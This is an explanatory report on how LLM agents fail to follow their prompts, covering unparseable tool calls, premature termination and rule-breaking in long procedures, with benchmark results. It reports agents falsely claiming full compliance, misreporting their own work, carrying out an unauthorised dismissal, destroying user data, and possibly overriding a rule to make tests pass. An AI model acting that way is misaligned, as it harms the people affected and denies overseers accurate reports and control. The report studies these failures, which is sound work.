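# Prompt misalignment in LLM agents: unparseable outputs and premature termination of tasks

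## How an agent takes a step, and what prompt misalignment means

Prompt misalignment is a mismatch between what an LLM agent's prompt requires and what the agent outputs. A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text. An agent is an LLM run in a loop, where it repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The agent's prompt lists the available actions and explains how to write them, which rules to follow and when to stop. A misaligned agent may write something that the surrounding software cannot run, stop too early, or break a rule that it followed in earlier steps. These failures can occur even when the model is able to do the task.

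### The agent loop

A model on its own only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. The harness is the software that does these things for it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the most popular definition, agent = model + harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives a stricter one that requires four parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's input; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. All four must operate during the task. This separates an agent harness from an evaluation harness, which scores the result afterwards.

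*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes a single step. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and the current folder, and the user's request. Each message has a role that sets its priority, from system (highest) through developer and user to assistant (lowest). The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are short pieces of text coded as numbers, and generates new tokens in reply. The reply contains either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments (for instance, a shell command that prints a file). If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again.

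Codex's requests are stateless, meaning the server keeps no record of the conversation between queries, so Codex sends the whole history with each one. The only information the agent has about the run at step 40 is therefore the text the harness gives the model at that step. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with its prompt, reasoning, actions and results in order.

The parser is the part of the harness that extracts an action from the model's reply so that a tool can run it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, places this job in an "action interface" that maps model outputs to actions such as function calls, shell commands and browser actions. A person can guess what a command with a missing bracket should have been, but a parser is ordinary code and can repair the command only if a programmer has written a rule for that case.

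### Actions as text and actions as tool calls

Early agents wrote their actions as plain text in a prescribed layout, and most were modelled on *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At time *t*, a ReAct agent chooses its next action based on its context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the sequence of its observations *o* and actions *a* so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An element of *L* is called a thought. A thought does not change the outside world or return an observation, but it is added to the context the agent uses to choose its next action.

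Yao and colleagues allowed the agent three actions for answering questions from Wikipedia. *search[entity]* returned the first five sentences of an article, *lookup[string]* returned the next sentence that contained the string, and *finish[answer]* ended the task. They gave the model, Google's PaLM-540B, no special training for the main experiment. It learned the layout of numbered thoughts, actions and observations from worked examples in the prompt, six for one set of questions and three for another. A harness for this format has to find the action line in the model's text and match it against the permitted patterns, so it finds no match when the model strays from the layout.

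Current harnesses mostly use native tool calls. Developers train the model to emit calls in a fixed structure, and the programming interface returns them to the harness separately from the prose. In Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Stop reasons and fallback*, a response that calls a tool contains a block with the tool's name and input, and a field that gives "tool_use" as the reason the model stopped writing.

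Native calls still need a parser. In an example in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the call is a string of text with a function name and its arguments between two tags. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a project that trains agents to use a logic solver, relies on a parser written for the call format of Qwen models. The agent developer no longer sees the parsing, but it can still fail. For example, Anthropic warns that a response that reaches its length limit in the middle of a call contains an incomplete call, and the developer then has to repeat the request with a higher limit.

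Some harnesses support both formats. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, runs a set of software-repair tasks with native calls by default. For models that don't support them, it uses text instead and requires each response to contain one fenced block with a command. The tasks are the same either way, but the model has to follow different formatting rules.

### How a run ends

A loop needs a termination rule, the condition that ends the run. Under an explicit rule, the agent performs a special action to show that it has finished, such as ReAct's *finish[answer]* or, in EvalScope's repair tasks, printing a set phrase followed by its code changes. Under an implicit rule, which Codex uses, the run ends as soon as the agent sends a message with no tool call. Bolin points out that this message may answer the request or ask the user a question, and control passes to the user in either case.

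The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supports both rules in Inspect, its evaluation software. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a page of the Inspect documentation, the explicit rule is the default. The loop runs until the model calls a tool named *submit()*, and if a response contains no tool call, the harness sends a message encouraging the model to continue or submit. If a developer turns off the submit tool, Inspect uses the implicit rule. UK AISI prefers the explicit rule partly because models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. The implicit rule would end the task at that point, because it stops the loop at any response without a tool call, whether the agent has finished or has left out the call by mistake.

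*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared the documentation and code of agent frameworks and found that most rely on some signal from the model to end the loop. Many also cap the number of steps as a backstop. The loop in *Sequent-Prover* stops when the model makes an attempt without a tool call, when it emits a finish marker, or after ten iterations. *Sequent-Prover* records the first two endings as "success", so a wrong answer without a tool call would also count as a success.

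The sample tool loop in Anthropic's documentation continues while the stop reason is "tool_use" and returns any other response as final. The other stop reasons include a refusal and a response cut off for length, so the same page advises developers to check for each value. Without those checks, the loop would end the run when a response is cut off and return the incomplete text as final.

### The context window

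The prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, which is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. Bolin notes that the window has to hold the output as well as the input. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it.

The harness determines what happens when the context window is full. By default, Inspect ends the run and notes the reason in the log. The developer can instead choose truncation, which trims the conversation by roughly 30%, or compaction, which usually replaces earlier parts of the trajectory with a summary. Codex compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length. The harness in the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for overflow after every tool result, before it queries the model again.

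The text that the model sees can therefore differ from the trajectory. If a harness summarises the user's first message along with everything else, the model still sees a rule from that message only if the summary includes it.

### An invented run of six steps

Suppose a user gives a coding agent this task: rename the setting "timeout" to "timeout_seconds" throughout a project, keep old configuration files working, edit nothing in the folder "vendor", and run the tests before finishing. The harness adds its own rules, namely one tool call per response and a call to *submit* at the end. A good run could go like this:

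1. The agent searches the project for "timeout" and gets back three files, one of them in "vendor".
2. It changes the two files outside "vendor" with a single patch.
3. It runs the tests. The result is several thousand lines of log with one failure in the middle, a test that loads an old configuration file.
4. It adds a line of code that accepts the old name as well.
5. It runs the tests again, and they pass.
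6. It calls *submit* with a short description of the change.

Step 2 could fail to produce an action the parser can read. The patch contains quotation marks, and the tool call format requires a backslash before each one. If the model omits a backslash, the argument ends in the middle of a line of code and the parser finds no valid call. The files then stay unchanged, even if the patch was correct. Or, at step 3, the agent could write that it will now run the tests and then stop, without including an action to execute.

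Under an implicit termination rule, the same sentence at step 3 would also end the run early, before the tests run. The explicit rule in this example lets the harness send a reminder instead, but the agent can still end the run early by calling *submit* right after the failed test. When it does, it might report that one test still fails, which is admitted incompleteness, or that everything passes, which is a false completion claim.

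An instruction could get lost at step 4. Thousands of lines of log now separate the rule about "vendor" from the point at which the model is writing, and a compaction may have removed the rule altogether. The agent edits the file in "vendor", the failing test passes, and the run ends with a normal *submit*. The harness reports no error because every call was valid, so only someone who compares the actions with the original prompt will find the breach.

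### What the label covers

Prompt misalignment is a mismatch between an agent's output and the prompt's requirements for how the agent conducts the run. These requirements cover the form of its actions, the standing rules, and the conditions for stopping. If the term also covered the requirement for a correct result, it would include every failure and no longer be useful.

A wrong answer in valid form is not prompt misalignment. If the line added at step 4 treats old values as milliseconds when they were seconds, the agent has made a mistake about the project but has not broken any rule about how to work. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, makes a similar distinction between failed runs with "wrong output" and those with a "malformed loop". The two kinds of failure can overlap, since an agent may give a wrong answer because it skipped the required tests, but *WorldBench*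 puts each failed run in only one category.

The label also excludes an agent that pursues aims of its own, which is what "misalignment" usually suggests in writing on AI safety. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests for "agentic misalignment", in which an agent chooses a harmful action over failing at its task. Such an agent may format every call correctly, and a missing backslash is not evidence of a hidden aim. The edit to "vendor" is harder to classify, because the agent might have lost the rule or overridden it to get the test to pass. Its written reasoning may not show which happened, because for some models in *AM-Bench*, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, harmful choices came with partial reasoning more often than with full reasoning.

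"Prompt misalignment" has no agreed definition, and researchers use "misalignment" for several different problems. The use closest to this report's is in *SEAlign* (2025), which ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model in the OpenHands harness on software-repair tasks. A major cause of failure, which the paper calls misalignment, was that the model could hardly follow the harness's complicated instructions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies the word to individual tool calls that do not fit the user's request. In one example, the user wants to request $30, but the agent proposes to send money instead, in a call that any parser would accept. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, counts as misalignment both failures to do what the developer explicitly asked and failures to infer what the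 developer meant.

The behaviours go by many names, such as format violation, instruction-following failure and premature stop. *AgentRx* (2026) has a category called "Invalid Invocation", which covers both calls that software cannot parse and calls with bad or missing arguments. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, sort failures by the ability that broke down. They count a malformed call as a tool-use failure, a broken formatting rule as an instruction-following failure, a forgotten instruction as a long-context failure, and a premature answer as a planning failure. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, derive six clusters of failure from 27 earlier papers. One cluster is errors in tool calls and another is decline over long runs, but none is named for stopping early.

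Papers that use the same term can define it differently. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) lists "Premature Termination" separately from "Disobey Task Specification", although an agent that stops too soon has often done both. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the required end conditions hold, and pairs it with the opposite fault, "termination miss", in which the agent continues after its final answer. *Agent-Diff* (2026) defines premature termination more narrowly, requiring that the agent conclude the task is complete and fail to recognise the work that remains. An agent that stops and admits that one test still fails meets the *Diagnosing with Insights* definition but not the *Agent-Diff* one, so researchers using different definitions could report different rates of premature termination for the same runs.

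## Why long and complex prompts are followed only in part

The invented coding agent in the previous section had to follow five rules while renaming a setting. Real prompts contain many more. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract checkable rules from an agent's prompt and then compare the agent's trajectory with them. From an airline customer-service agent's prompt, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its actions. Under one of these rules, the agent must make only one tool call at a time and must not write to the customer in the same message.

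Sharma and colleagues applied the tool to 424 trajectories from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark scores a run by the final state of a database and by what the agent told the customer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which it got a perfect score. It most often broke a rule by sending text along with a tool call, which it did in 128 of 140 trajectories. OpenAI's o4-mini never did this, but it changed customers' accounts without the required identity check seven times. All the models compared date from 2024 or 2025.

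*SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of science problems with added constraints on the answer, found a similar split. As the number of constraints rose from two to five, compliance dropped steeply for nearly all models, while correctness stayed comparatively stable. Both results fit the common explanation that format and procedure rules compete with the task for the model's attention, though neither study measured attention inside the model.

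### The arithmetic of joint compliance

If an agent independently follows each of a prompt's *k* rules with probability *q*, it follows all of them with probability *q*ᵏ. With 20 rules and 95% compliance with each, it complies fully in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To comply fully in 95% of runs, it would have to follow each rule 99.7% of the time. With the 104 rules of the airline prompt, even 98% compliance with each would result in full compliance in only 12% of runs.

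Treating the rules as independent is an approximation, and the true rate of full compliance can be far from the estimate. If an agent follows each of 20 rules in 95% of runs, it may break all 20 in the same 5% of runs and comply fully in the rest. It may also break exactly one rule in every run, each equally often, and so never comply fully.

Failures tend to occur together. A hard task can make several rules difficult to follow at once, and a single action can break two overlapping rules. Sharma and colleagues point out that AgentPex may list the ban on text beside a tool call twice, as a format rule and as a workflow rule, and then penalise one message under both. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested the assumption that failures are independent on 14 models. Every model satisfied all its constraints more often than *q*ᵏ predicts, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0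 with three. The paper attributes the difference to some tasks making every constraint in them harder to follow.

The chance of meeting each rule, *q*, also falls as rules accumulate, so full compliance is rarer than a constant *q* would predict. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, with *k* constraints, the average rate of meeting each one was roughly 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹. At eight constraints, models met each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The 5.7% is well above 40.7% multiplied by itself eight times, which is less than 0.1%, because the 40.7% is an average over strong and weak models, and the strong ones can account for most of the full passes.

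### Rules from several sources

A coding agent has to follow the user's message and the harness's own instructions, called the system prompt. It may also have to follow a file of project rules in the repository, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and "skill" files with instructions for particular jobs. Some harnesses also add reminders during the run and notes saved from earlier sessions.

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents follow all of these together, using 217 tasks in 34 packaged software environments. Each task has a checklist averaging 32.7 yes-or-no items. To draw up the checklists, the researchers ran a reference agent 16 times on each task, had GPT-5.1 propose checks from the trajectories, and reviewed the merged lists with human annotators. They then ran eight models in three coding harnesses. Three models judged each run, and items that did not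 apply in a run did not count. The table gives the average over the three judges.

| Model | Single checks passed | Tasks with all checks passed | Same, in Claude Code | Same, in Kilo | Same, in Droid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.64% | 28.11% | 28.39% | 20.00% | 40.17% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.86% | 18.15% | 18.60% | 16.45% | 15.38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.94% | 14.68% | 14.82% | 15.16% | 11.97% |
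| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.10% | 14.65% | 16.71% | 4.44% | 7.78% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.10% | 12.95% | 14.42% | 5.02% | 8.68% |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.38% | 12.73% | 13.89% | 7.01% | 7.69% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.34% | 9.81% | 11.04% | 4.52% | 3.42% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.75% | 9.66% | 10.83% | 3.70% | 5.24% |

If checks failed independently, a model that passes 85.64% of them would pass every check in a task with the average 32.7 checks about 0.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 28.11% of tasks, so its failures are strongly concentrated in certain tasks, although differences in checklist length explain part of the gap. The same model passed more individual checks in Kilo than in Claude Code (89.26% against 84.39%) but completed fewer tasks without a failure. A high pass rate on individual checks is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent passes all of them.

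Most models did worst in the Kilo or Droid harness. Some of the difference between harnesses may come from different tasks, because the overall averages are close to those for Claude Code, which suggests that most tasks ran in Claude Code. Models generally did well on rules from saved notes, but on rules from skill files, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 58.45% of cases and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12.33%.

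The main tasks contain no contradictions between sources, but Ding and colleagues wrote 32 more with exactly one contradiction each and recorded which source the agent followed. All eight models usually followed the system prompt (61.1% to 94.4% of cases) and the user (66.7% to 95.7%) over a repository file. The models differed when the user contradicted the system prompt. Gemini 3 Pro followed the system prompt 60.4% of the time, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 followed the user 64.0% of the time. The set is small, but it suggests that a conflicting instruction is most likely to override a rule that appears only in a repository file.

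### Procedures with branches

Many prompts describe a procedure with conditions, such as using the location in the user's message if there is one and looking it up otherwise. *COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can depart from such a procedure. In trace misalignment, the agent takes a path that the instructions do not permit, for instance by looking up a location that the user has already given. In execution misalignment, it reaches the right step but carries it out wrongly. The paper's example is an agent that invents a passenger's date of birth instead of fetching it from a profile.

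Wang and colleagues varied the two sources of difficulty separately, using a ReAct agent with the model GLM-5.1. The agent took exactly the right path in 80% of cases with 2 successive branch points and in 25% with 10. If every branch carried the same independent risk, a success rate of 80% at 2 branches would imply about 33% at 10. With only 20 cases at each level, the difference between 33% and 25% is less than two cases.

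The other test raised the number of tool interactions within one step from 3 to 27, with 30 cases at each level. The share of fully correct runs fell from 100% to 66.7%, though not steadily. A 66.7% success rate over 27 interactions corresponds to about 98.5% per interaction, so an agent that looks reliable on single calls can still fail a third of such steps.

In the larger evaluation, which covered 3,000 runs on 120 cases from three existing benchmarks, steps carried out wrongly were a more common problem than wrong paths. GLM-5.1, this time as annotator, attributed failures in 38.10% of the runs to a step carried out wrongly and in 12.93% to a wrong path. These proportions are approximate because GLM-5.1 was also one of the five models tested and no human independently checked its annotations.

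### Policy documents of 20 to 124 pages

Companies often give an agent a whole policy manual and a short request. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents 65 such tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task has its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages, which the agent must find among the company's files and read with its tools. The researchers changed names, thresholds and deadlines between tasks, so an agent cannot rely on a policy from another task.

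Short programs check the final state of the files, mailboxes, calendars and tickets against 824 criteria, an average of 12.7 per task. About 28% of the criteria check for actions the agent must not have taken. For example, if a task requires adding three interviews to a calendar of 283 events, the final calendar must contain exactly 286. A run passes only if it meets every criterion. Panavas and colleagues ran each task four times with 30 configurations of 20 models, all in a harness built on OpenHands.

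The best configuration on the July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 at maximum reasoning effort, passed 36.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 23.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21.9%, both also at maximum effort. Runs had an average of 12.7 criteria, so a 36.2% pass rate corresponds to meeting each criterion about 92% of the time, if the criteria are independent. When the researchers allowed one failed criterion per run, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to roughly 46%. The missed criterion was often a control, such as an approval or a hold, so the runs that passed only under the looser grading were not necessarily safe.

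In the failed trajectories, agents often had the relevant rule available. In a human resources task, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise an involuntary dismissal, but a vice president who is not one of them orders a dismissal by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for an authorisation from the two named people, found none, and carried out the dismissal anyway.

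Claude Opus 4.8 made a different mistake with a $7,500 expense that needed a manager's approval. It looked up who had posted the approval, which was a junior analyst approving his own expense. In its reasoning, it then confused the analyst with the financial controller and cleared the expense.

In a pharmacy task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent a case to the insurer even though a laboratory report was one day too old. It never opened the report, but the date was in the file name. It then reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure." Nearly every failed run ended with a similar claim.

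More reasoning effort did not reliably help. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged, and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points. Context length probably contributes to some of these failures, since an agent may read a rule dozens of tool calls before the rule applies, but the runs did not overflow the context window.

An agent can also miss a rule because it never reads it. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration, recorded which sections of a handbook agents opened in 6,750 runs. On average, they opened 29.3% of the policies their task required. Combinations of model and harness that read more also passed more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.77). Within one of the three task areas, however, successful runs had read only one percentage point more than failed ones, so reading the policy was not enough to pass.

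### Broken rules in real coding sessions

Developers add and change rules as they work, which benchmarks with fixed rules don't capture. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* covers 20,574 real sessions, most of them from between September 2024 and April 2026. Its main evidence is developer pushback, meaning messages that correct or object to what the agent did. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 episodes of possible misalignment from the sessions, with quotations, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the quotations supported. Two human annotators checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

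In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated. This is a share of episodes, not sessions. For example, agents asked for confirmation after the developer had forbidden it, or turned a small database change into a full migration. The share was 49.49% in command-line tools, where developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work, and 32.26% in code editors.

In 22.58% of episodes the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In 27.56% of these episodes it had also violated a stated constraint, for example by failing to meet a condition and then reporting that it had met it. Misalignment per user message became less frequent over the period, but misreporting and constraint violations each grew as a share of the remaining misalignment.

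Pushback captures some kinds of failure more often than others. Developers are likely to complain when an agent ignores an explicit instruction, but if they quietly fix a small bug themselves, the log doesn't show it. The study acknowledges this unevenness, which probably raises its reported share of constraint violations.

The causes are less certain than the violations. GPT-5.4 inferred them from the developer's objections and the surrounding conversation, and its labels matched those of human experts 72% of the time. The experts agreed with each other only 65% of the time before they discussed their differences. GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% of constraint violations to "instruction-following failure". Under the codebook, this label applies only when the agent disregarded a clear instruction and the log contains no evidence of a more specific reason, so it mostly restates the violation. GPT-5.4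 labeled only 4.30% of all episodes "context loss", which means that the output was inconsistent with something established earlier in the conversation.

### Whether the prompt is at fault

Vague or contradictory prompts cause some of these failures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* attributes 15.36% of episodes to an underspecified instruction and could not determine a cause in another 26.85%, so the true share may be higher. Vague instructions account for 44.10% of the episodes in which the agent misread what the developer wanted. In one, a developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of page buttons, which is a reasonable reading of the request.

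Even the category of stated constraints is not clear-cut. In one of the study's examples, an agent's changes to a cloud configuration destroyed user data. The example is annotated as a violation of a stated constraint, but according to the accompanying description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss became visible.

Prompts also rarely show which rules are mandatory. Sharma and colleagues found 11 instances in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did simple sums without the calculator tool that the prompt required. If the sum is right, a developer might consider the shortcut sensible or a breach, and the prompt doesn't make clear which it is. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers mark mandatory rules separately from advice.

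The true share of fully compliant runs could be higher than the table shows. Ding and colleagues audited a sample of their checklist items and found more than 95% to be objective and decidable. If nearly 5% are not, a task with 32.7 items contains about 1.6 doubtful ones, and a single one can cause a compliant run to be marked as a failure.

But the objection does not explain the clearest cases. Ding and colleagues removed contradictions from their main tasks, and no model passed all checks in more than 28.11% of them. Panavas and colleagues revised any criterion that a correct reading of the handbook could not satisfy. The dismissal rule named the two people who could authorise a dismissal, and GPT-5.5 had established that neither had done so.

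Repeating a clear rule when agents break it does not always work either. *MetaAct* (2026) showed agents the exact rule they had just broken and gave them two more attempts. They then complied in 88.1% of cases on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, but in only 35.1% in SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments.

### Compiling procedures into code

If an agent cannot reliably ketrack of a whole procedure, the harness can do so instead. Wang and colleagues' system treats written instructions like source code. Before any run, it splits the document at headings and numbered steps, and a language model labels each piece and extracts its actions and conditions. Ordinary code then assembles the results into a tree and converts the tree into a graph whose nodes are steps and decisions.

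During the run, a controller shows the agent one node at a time, with the instructions for that node. The agent proposes a result, and the controller checks it against the node's requirements. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and another attempt. The controller moves to the next node only after a result passes.

A rough calculation shows why this can help. An agent that performs each of 20 steps correctly 95% of the time completes all 20 in about 36% of runs. If a checker catches every error and the agent repairs 88.1% of them, the WebShop rate in *MetaAct*, that figure rises to about 89%. With the SciWorld repair rate of 35.1%, it rises to only about 52%.

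Wang and colleagues tested the system with five agent interfaces and five models. Success rose in all 25 combinations, and the average went from 43.20% to 73.10%. Hermes Agent with GLM-5.1 had the best result, rising from 50.00% to 83.33%. In a further test on 85 cases with Claude Code and GLM-5.1, most of the gain came from the graph. Success rose from 40.00% to 70.59% when the controller chose the path, and to 74.12% when it also checked results. The benefit of the checks is doubtful because they slightly reduced success on the full set of 120 cases.

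The system made 26% more model calls and took two and a half times as long per case. It also scored 4.00 points lower than the plain agents on airline tasks. One of these tasks requires the agent to cancel every reservation that meets a condition, but the compiled procedure did not represent this repetition, and the agent often stopped after cancelling one.

Compilation moves the problem of following the instructions to an earlier stage, where a model can still misread them. Wang and colleagues do not guarantee that the graph matches the text. Their integrations also include corrections specific to each benchmark, so a company that compiled its own handbook might see smaller gains.

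A simpler option is to enforce only the most important rules in code, for example by blocking any dismissal that lacks the right authorisation. Panavas and colleagues recommend this for hard controls. But such guards can become too strict as they accumulate. In a *MetaAct* stress test that combined many rules with overlapping scopes, the guards blocked 51.20% of actions, up from 34.65%.

### Adapting the harness to the model

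A developer can also adapt the harness (the prompt, tools and checks) for a particular model. Yang and colleagues automated this for small models on seven routine business tasks. Their optimiser runs the agent on training examples and passes the failed trajectories to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which edits the harness. The optimiser keeps a new version only if scores improve, and each search costs at most $20.

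The adapted harnesses significantly improved results in 16 of the 21 combinations of task and model. The average success rate of gemma-4-26b-a4b rose from 31.4% to 80.2%, compared with 89.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the unadapted harness. On a budget-approval task, gemma-4-26b-a4b's success rate rose from 75.0% to 98.3%. The new harness for that task gave the model a fixed sequence of steps and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message to the same person twice.

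Of the successful adaptations, 81% addressed failures to follow instructions, and 86% added text to the prompt. A longer prompt can therefore improve compliance when the added text settles decisions that the model would otherwise have to make. Better compliance does not explain all of the gain, because 81% of the adaptations also supplied missing knowledge, such as how a database's tables are named.

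In a controlled test, average success with adapted harnesses fell from 89.1% to 68.0% as the examples within a task became more varied. The weakest model, ministral-3-8b, gained nothing on four of the seven tasks. Adaptations also did not transfer well between models, so a developer who changes the model has to repeat the search.

### Training on agent trajectories

The remaining repair is to train the model further. Before the new training in *SEAlign*, the Qwen2.5 coding model solved 3.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, in the OpenHands harness. A simpler test, fixing short functions, separates coding ability from the ability to work in a harness. The model fixed 54.3% of the functions when asked directly and 31.1% inside the harness, where its patch was incomplete or empty in 43.3% of runs.

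*SEAlign* collected 3,168 trajectories from stronger models on 186 tasks and merged the trajectories for each task into a tree that branches wherever two agents acted differently. It scored each action by the share of paths through it that ended in success. Two actions from the same point became a training pair if their scores differed by more than 0.5, which yielded 983 pairs.

Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the successful trajectories. It then learned to prefer the better action *a*⁺ to the worse action *a*⁻ in each pair, by minimising the average of

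−log σ( *β* log [*P*(*a*⁺)/*P*ref(*a*⁺)] − *β* log [*P*(*a*⁻)/*P*ref(*a*⁻)] ).

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to an action, *P*ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, *β* sets the strength of the preference, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the model shifts probability from the worse action to the better one.

After training, the model solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Lite. A model trained by imitation alone solved 13.0%, and one trained on preferences between whole trajectories instead of single actions solved 5.3%. On the short functions, success inside the harness doubled to 62.8%, while success without it fell from 54.3% to 52.4%. Training therefore improved the model's use of the harness and not its underlying skill at repairing code. Both training and testing used OpenHands, so the experiment does not show whether the gain carries over to another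 harness.

The 3.7% figure is for one small model in 2025, and *SEAlign* also lists 40.7% for OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later small models start from a higher baseline. In the 2026 experiments of Yang and colleagues, qwen3-coder-30b-a3b completed 60.6% of code-refactoring tasks in an unadapted harness, although these tasks are not comparable with SWE-bench Lite. The model still occasionally wrote a tool call in XML when the harness required JSON.

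## Outputs the harness cannot parse

Output is unparseable when the harness's parser cannot extract a valid action from it. For example, if a model writes a tool call in XML but the harness reads only JSON (a text format that stores data as named fields), the tool call fails even if the model chose the right tool. The cause may be the model's text or the software between the model and the harness, and the developer often sees the same error in both cases.

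### From tokens to an executed action

Suppose a harness offers a tool named *read_file*, which requires a path and accepts an optional line number. To read from line 25 of a file, the model should write

`{"name": "read_file", "input": {"path": "notes.txt", "start_line": 25}}`

between two markers that set the call apart from prose. The model generates this text token by token. The parser finds the markers, takes the text between them and decodes it as JSON. The harness then counts the calls, looks up the tool's name, compares the arguments with the tool's schema (a formal description of its fields and their types) and runs the tool. The call can fail at any of these steps.

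| Fault | What the model writes | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong delimiters | The correct JSON in a Markdown code block, without the markers | Finding the call |
| Broken JSON | `{"name": "read_file", "input": {"path": "notes.txt"}` | Decoding |
| Truncation at the output limit | `{"name": "read_file", "input": {"pa` | Decoding |
| Several actions | Two complete calls where the harness allows one | Counting the calls |
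| Unknown tool | `"name": "open_file"` | Looking up the tool |
| Missing argument | `"input": {"start_line": 25}` | Checking the schema |
| Mistyped argument | `"start_line": "twenty-five"` | Checking the schema |

The parser cannot turn some of these outputs into data at all. *OUTPUT_PARSING_FAILURE*, a help page for the agent framework LangChain, gives the example of a JSON object that breaks off after the field name "foo" and a colon. The field has no value and the object has no closing brace, so the decoder stops with an error.

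Other outputs decode correctly but are invalid because they break one of the harness's rules. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes debugging the model Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The model's output was sometimes invalid because it called an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not among the tools in the current request.

If the harness can parse a faulty call, it can help the model repair it by identifying exactly which tool or argument is wrong. An unparseable call may not show which tool was intended, and a parser that infers one could run the wrong action.

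A call that passes every check can still fail when the tool runs. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real online tools and found that servers sometimes return a success code with a message that an argument was wrong. A harness that looks only at the status code would treat some failed calls as successes. In the browser tasks, Qwen3-coder scored 88.66% when its calls were compared with reference calls, but 29.25% when the calls were run and their results checked. Unreliable tools account for part of that gap.

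### Malformed calls in the KAMI traces

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 trajectories by hand to see how such errors develop. The trajectories come from the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), a benchmark of office tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. Roig sampled 30 runs of each of ten tasks for each of three models: Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The models ran without extended reasoning, had 29 tools, and could give at most 20 responses per run, with one tool call in each.

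In one run, Granite 4 Small had to create a folder and two empty files, but it left out the last closing brace of its first tool call. The harness replied that it had found no valid tool call and asked for valid JSON with the necessary characters escaped. Granite made 19 more attempts, all of which failed. It repeated the same call, changed the escaping even though that had not been the problem, and switched to a different tool, but still left out the final brace.

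This was Granite's only failure in 30 runs of that task. In another simple task, copying two lines from a long file, it failed six times, each time because it could not recover from a tool-call error. At least two other runs recovered from the same kind of error. All seven failures in the two tasks therefore came from the form of the calls, and the 53 successful runs show that the model could do both tasks.

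Granite also had trouble with programs written inside JSON. A line break in a JSON string is written as a backslash followed by the letter n. Granite sometimes wrote two or three backslashes, so the JSON decoded without error but the Python program inside it contained stray backslashes and would not run. In one such run, the agent tried a one-line test program, which worked, but it then stopped using Python and gave an answer without calculating it.

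Llama 4 Maverick tried to send several calls at once in most of its runs. The harness rejected them, but the prompt did not say that only one call was allowed at a time, because a software patch had accidentally deleted that rule. In the folder task, Maverick usually switched to single calls after one to three error messages, and all 30 runs succeeded. A count of rejected calls would make Maverick look bad at following instructions, even though the relevant instruction was missing from the prompt.

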